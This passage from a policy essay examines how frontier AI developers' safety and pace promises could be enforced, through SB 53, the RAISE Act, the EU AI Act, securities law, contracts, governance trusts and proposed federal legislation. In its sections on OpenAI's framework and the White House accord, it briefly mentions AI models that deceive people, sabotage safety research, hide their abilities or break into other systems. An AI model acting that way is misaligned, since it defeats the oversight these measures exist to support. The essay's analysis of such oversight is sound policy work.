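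That effect on colleagues could weaken a promise even if OpenAI's account is correct. Suppose that 20 employees know about a secret breach and each independently has a 10% chance of telling an evaluator. The chance that at least one tells is 88%. If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance to 2%, that figure falls to 33%. By the earlier formula, the penalty needed to deter a breach worth $2 billion would then rise from $2.3 billion to about $6 billion.

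A company could give staff a written list of what they may tell an evaluator without asking permission, so that they are less afraid to speak. The first item should be evidence that the company has broken a public promise.

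## Making a promise legally binding

An employee or evaluator who finds that a company has broken a promise can do little more than publicise the breach unless someone has the power to punish the company. A developer can give that power to investors, business partners or trustees, and legislators can give it to a regulator. The promise's credibility then depends on whether whoever holds the power has a reason to use it.

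### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must also update the framework every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). SB 53 does not require any promise about pace, but if a company wrote a compute cap into its framework, California could fine it for exceeding the cap.

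The company can also remove the cap later. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes much the same duties.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, follow it, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They have a duty to stop otherwise, though each company decides what counts as acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

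| Law | Must a company follow its own framework? | How it may amend the framework | Maximum penalty | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | At any time, publishing the change and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation | One public complaint, against OpenAI; no known fine |
| RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Much as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None, because the law is not yet in force |
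| EU AI Act and code | Yes, if it signed the code | At any time, with reasons, sending the new version to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission gained the power to fine in August 2026; no known fine |

### What the fines can deter

The American fines are far too small to deter a company from breaking an expensive promise. By the condition used earlier, a company that would gain $2 billion by breaking a hold needs to face a penalty of at least $2 billion, even if the breach is certain to be discovered. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. At the rate Gan reports for mid-2026, Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure about every 24 minutes. Even if a court treated each day of a 90-day breach as a separate violation, the maximum total would be $90 million.

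An analysis for the California Legislature lists the amendments that weakened SB 53, including one that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Even a $10 million penalty would not have changed a $2 billion decision.

The maximum European fine rises with a company's annual turnover. For a developer with $100 billion in turnover it is $3 billion, which would deter the $2 billion breach if the chance of detection were at least two thirds. For a developer with $50 billion it is $1.5 billion, which would not deter the breach even if detection were certain. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market, and losing those sales could cost more than the fine. But a company that keeps its best model for internal research has no European sales of that model to lose.

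SB 53 probably does more to raise the chance that a breach is detected. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) explains that the law forbids retaliation against employees who report safety concerns and requires large developers to set up anonymous reporting channels. Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue the company themselves, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. As the earlier example of 20 employees showed, a small rise in each person's willingness to speak makes a breach much more likely to come out.

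The whistleblower protection has gaps where a promise about internal research would need it most. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so an employee who tells an outside evaluator such as METR may have no protection. The legislature also removed contractors from the protection. Another amendment removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosures. The company instead sends summaries of them to a state office, which keeps them confidential.

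A company can also decide which of its promises are legally enforceable. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If the more ambitious promises appear only in the voluntary document, California may have no way to enforce them.

### The complaint against OpenAI

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High risk for cybersecurity. Within days The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had pressed xAI over its late framework, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

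*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without special safeguards that its own framework called for. The framework called for them at the High level, to guard against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which it believed this model lacked. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

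OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work. Anthropic had treated similar uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 as a reason to apply stronger safeguards, whereas OpenAI concluded that it did not need them.

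Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was clear, and noted that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. This seems to me the most awkward point for OpenAI, because SB 53 makes updating easy, and a short amendment before the launch would have avoided the dispute. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said that the law requires little more of a company than choosing a plan and "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

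The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No charge, ruling or fine appears to have become public by early December, so nobody knows how a court would interpret a framework whose author says it is ambiguous. Until a court rules, company lawyers have reason to prefer vague wording. SB 53 also exempts misleading statements if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

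### Securities filings

A company that sells shares to the public faces much larger penalties for false statements. Under American securities law, it is liable to buyers if its registration statement is wrong about an important fact, even if the mistake was innocent. Its directors and the banks that manage the sale are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care.

If Anthropic's 2026 filing had included a false statement about how it applies its safety policy, and the truth had later lowered the share price by 5%, buyers would have lost about $3 billion on 825 million shares at $74, the middle of the estimated range. That is about 3,000 times the maximum California fine for a single violation, and thousands of investors would have had a reason to sue.

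The threat of liability may help explain why Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, even though it made no announcement in its newsroom. But securities law punishes false statements, and a change of plan does not make an earlier statement false. If Anthropic told investors that it observes a 14-day waiting period, it could later abolish the wait and report the change. Companies also routinely warn in their filings that their plans may change.

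Investors can't be relied on to enforce a promise to slow down. They can recover money only if they lose some, and breaking a safety promise may raise the share price. Securities liability is therefore better suited to enforcing honest reporting, such as in the audited compute disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose, than to enforcing a limit.

### Contracts

A contract can protect the promise itself if the other party wants the company to keep it. A customer who buys access to a model will seldom sue the company for releasing the next one too early. A charity, a university or a public agency might, and a lender could demand repayment if the company broke a limit written into its loan agreement.

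American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term whose purpose is to punish a breach rather than compensate for it. In the earlier example, Company B promised that a trustee would give $5 billion of the company's money to charity if the company broke its word. A court might well regard that as a penalty. It would be more likely to uphold the arrangement if Company B handed over the money first, under a trust that returned it only after the promise had expired. Company B would then have to do without the money for years, which is a real cost even if it keeps its promise.

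The parties to a contract can also release each other from it, so the enforcer should be someone who gains nothing by agreeing to a release. Rival developers would be the most eager to enforce a contract with each other, but antitrust law is an obstacle to such contracts.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic tries to protect its mission through rules about who controls the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders keep that vote even if they each give away the 80% of their equity they have pledged. They lose it once the holding company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days.

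The trust can replace directors who abandon a promise. It can also demand an outside review of a risk report. But the directors manage the company, and the trustees cannot themselves order a training run to stop. They could choose a board that would stop it, but this might take longer than the run. No outsider can sue the trustees for failing to act. Fortune reports that the trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it.

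The founders' vote guards against a different danger, pressure from shareholders. If Anthropic spent three months waiting while its rivals gained customers, angry shareholders could not outvote the founders and demand full speed. That makes a costly promise easier to keep, but it does not help if the founders change their minds, because the arrangement does not bind them.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Only shareholders with a substantial holding can sue over how directors strike that balance, and courts give directors wide latitude. The board can give up profit for safety, but the law rarely requires it to.

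In October 2025, OpenAI accepted conditions on its governance so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not oppose its restructuring. One condition gave a safety committee of its non-profit parent the power to halt a model's release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. OpenAI would find it harder to discard a condition agreed with two attorneys general than a policy of its own board. But the committee has to be willing to use this power, which applies to releases and does not limit research.

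### The White House accord

The federal government chose a voluntary approach in 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page safety accord, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models. Companies monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and use, including whether the models break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

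None of these layers sets a pace or obliges anyone to stop. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It does poorly on the five tests set out earlier because it has no specific trigger and no penalty.

The government could still turn the measures into law. The text allows for this, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering it. Existing law might also apply to a signatory that falsely claimed in public to have an outside auditor. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has long brought cases against companies that break their published privacy promises. Karpf cites a recent argument by Lina Khan, the commission's former chair, that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

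### Amodei's plan for legislation

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough". His November essay proposed that federal law do five things. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises them:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally. They would disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
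2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, possibly through a waiting period.
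5. Legislation would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three rules would mostly make the last two easier to enforce. The fifth is the closest to a general limit on pace but also the vaguest, since Amodei does not say what rate would be acceptable or how to measure it. He would pair the rules with stricter controls on China's access to chips and data centres, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

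Mowshowitz quotes Amodei adding two conditions: federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every rule.

Six weeks earlier, Politico had obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was quietly showing to members of Congress. The table compares the draft with the essay, using the accounts in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

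| Question | Draft bill, October | Essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| When could the government block a model? | If it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, by one of three listed routes | If it posed an unacceptable risk to the public |
| Who would decide? | A federal court, on a petition from the Commerce Department and without deferring to its view | The government, through a defined administrative process |
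| Who would test models? | Evaluators who certify themselves and whom the companies may pay | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| What would happen to state laws such as SB 53? | They would give way to the federal law | States could go further in most areas |

Hashim argues that the draft would have made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The court would have had to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer and its users, and Calvin noticed that the draft didn't require it to consider the harm of allowing the model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim does think the draft has good provisions on security and automated research.

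Anthropic had also told Congress in June not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

The November essay is much stronger than the draft on every point in the table. It may reflect a change of mind or a response to the backlash. An essay binds its author less than a bill does, because each principle could still be defined weakly. The text that Anthropic's lobbyists support in 2027 will be better evidence of what the company will accept.

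### Congress in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Like Anthropic's draft, it would replace state laws on frontier AI. It would make companies' safety work easier to check but would not limit how fast they develop AI.

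Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will then control both chambers, and their Senate leader's office has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction. Even if they do, a federal speed limit is unlikely to bind anyone in early 2027, when AI research will be speeding up according to several of the forecasts discussed earlier.

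### Regulatory capture

Critics on the right and left suspect the leading companies want rules because the rules would suit them. David Sacks made this charge against Amodei's September proposals and, according to a December Axios report, against the November plan. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf objects that Amodei wants the government to make everyone do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

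Rules can favour large companies because compliance has a fixed cost. If audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million spends half. SB 53 reduces this problem by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It is harder to prevent a subtler kind of regulatory capture, in which the industry supplies the definitions and the auditors, and eventually hires the regulators.

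Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. Companies have little opportunity to capture a liability system, because courts apply general rules after the harm. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion in damage. The average harm is $1 trillion, while the developer's average loss is only $10 billion. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability for this kind of reason, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough.

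Supporters of a law answer the charge of capture by arguing that the law would remove the penalty for slowing down alone. In the earlier table of payoffs, a company that slowed while its rival raced got nothing, and each got 4 if both raced. If a law made the expected penalty for racing more than 4, slowing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Each company could then expect the other to slow, and both would get 8. A power to block models works more directly, because a company gains little by racing to build something it isn't allowed to use or sell. Amodei's version of the argument is that it takes "the defection of one company to put the public at risk".

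The reply is convincing for a speed limit that applies equally to everyone, because the leading company would lose the most from it. It is a poor defense of weak auditing rules or of removing state laws, since neither hurts the leader. The charge of capture therefore applies much more to the October draft than to the November essay.

### Whether a company should set the pace at all

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but his deeper objection is that the choice does not belong to Amodei. Anthropic was winning the race while calling for a slower one, and its worries were not enough to delay its share sale. Karpf expects commercial ambition to distort good intentions in predictable ways. The people who would bear the risk also have no vote on Anthropic's board, however good its trustees are.

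By November Amodei had accepted part of this, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He and Karpf still disagree about how much the companies should shape the law that replaces self-regulation.

While no law exists, however, a company has to choose its own pace, because carrying on at full speed is also a choice. Karpf's argument is a good reason not to accept a voluntary promise in place of a law, but it does not excuse a company for dropping the promise in the meantime. A developer could respect both points by promising to keep a fixed limit until a public agency sets a different one, so that only the agency could relax it.
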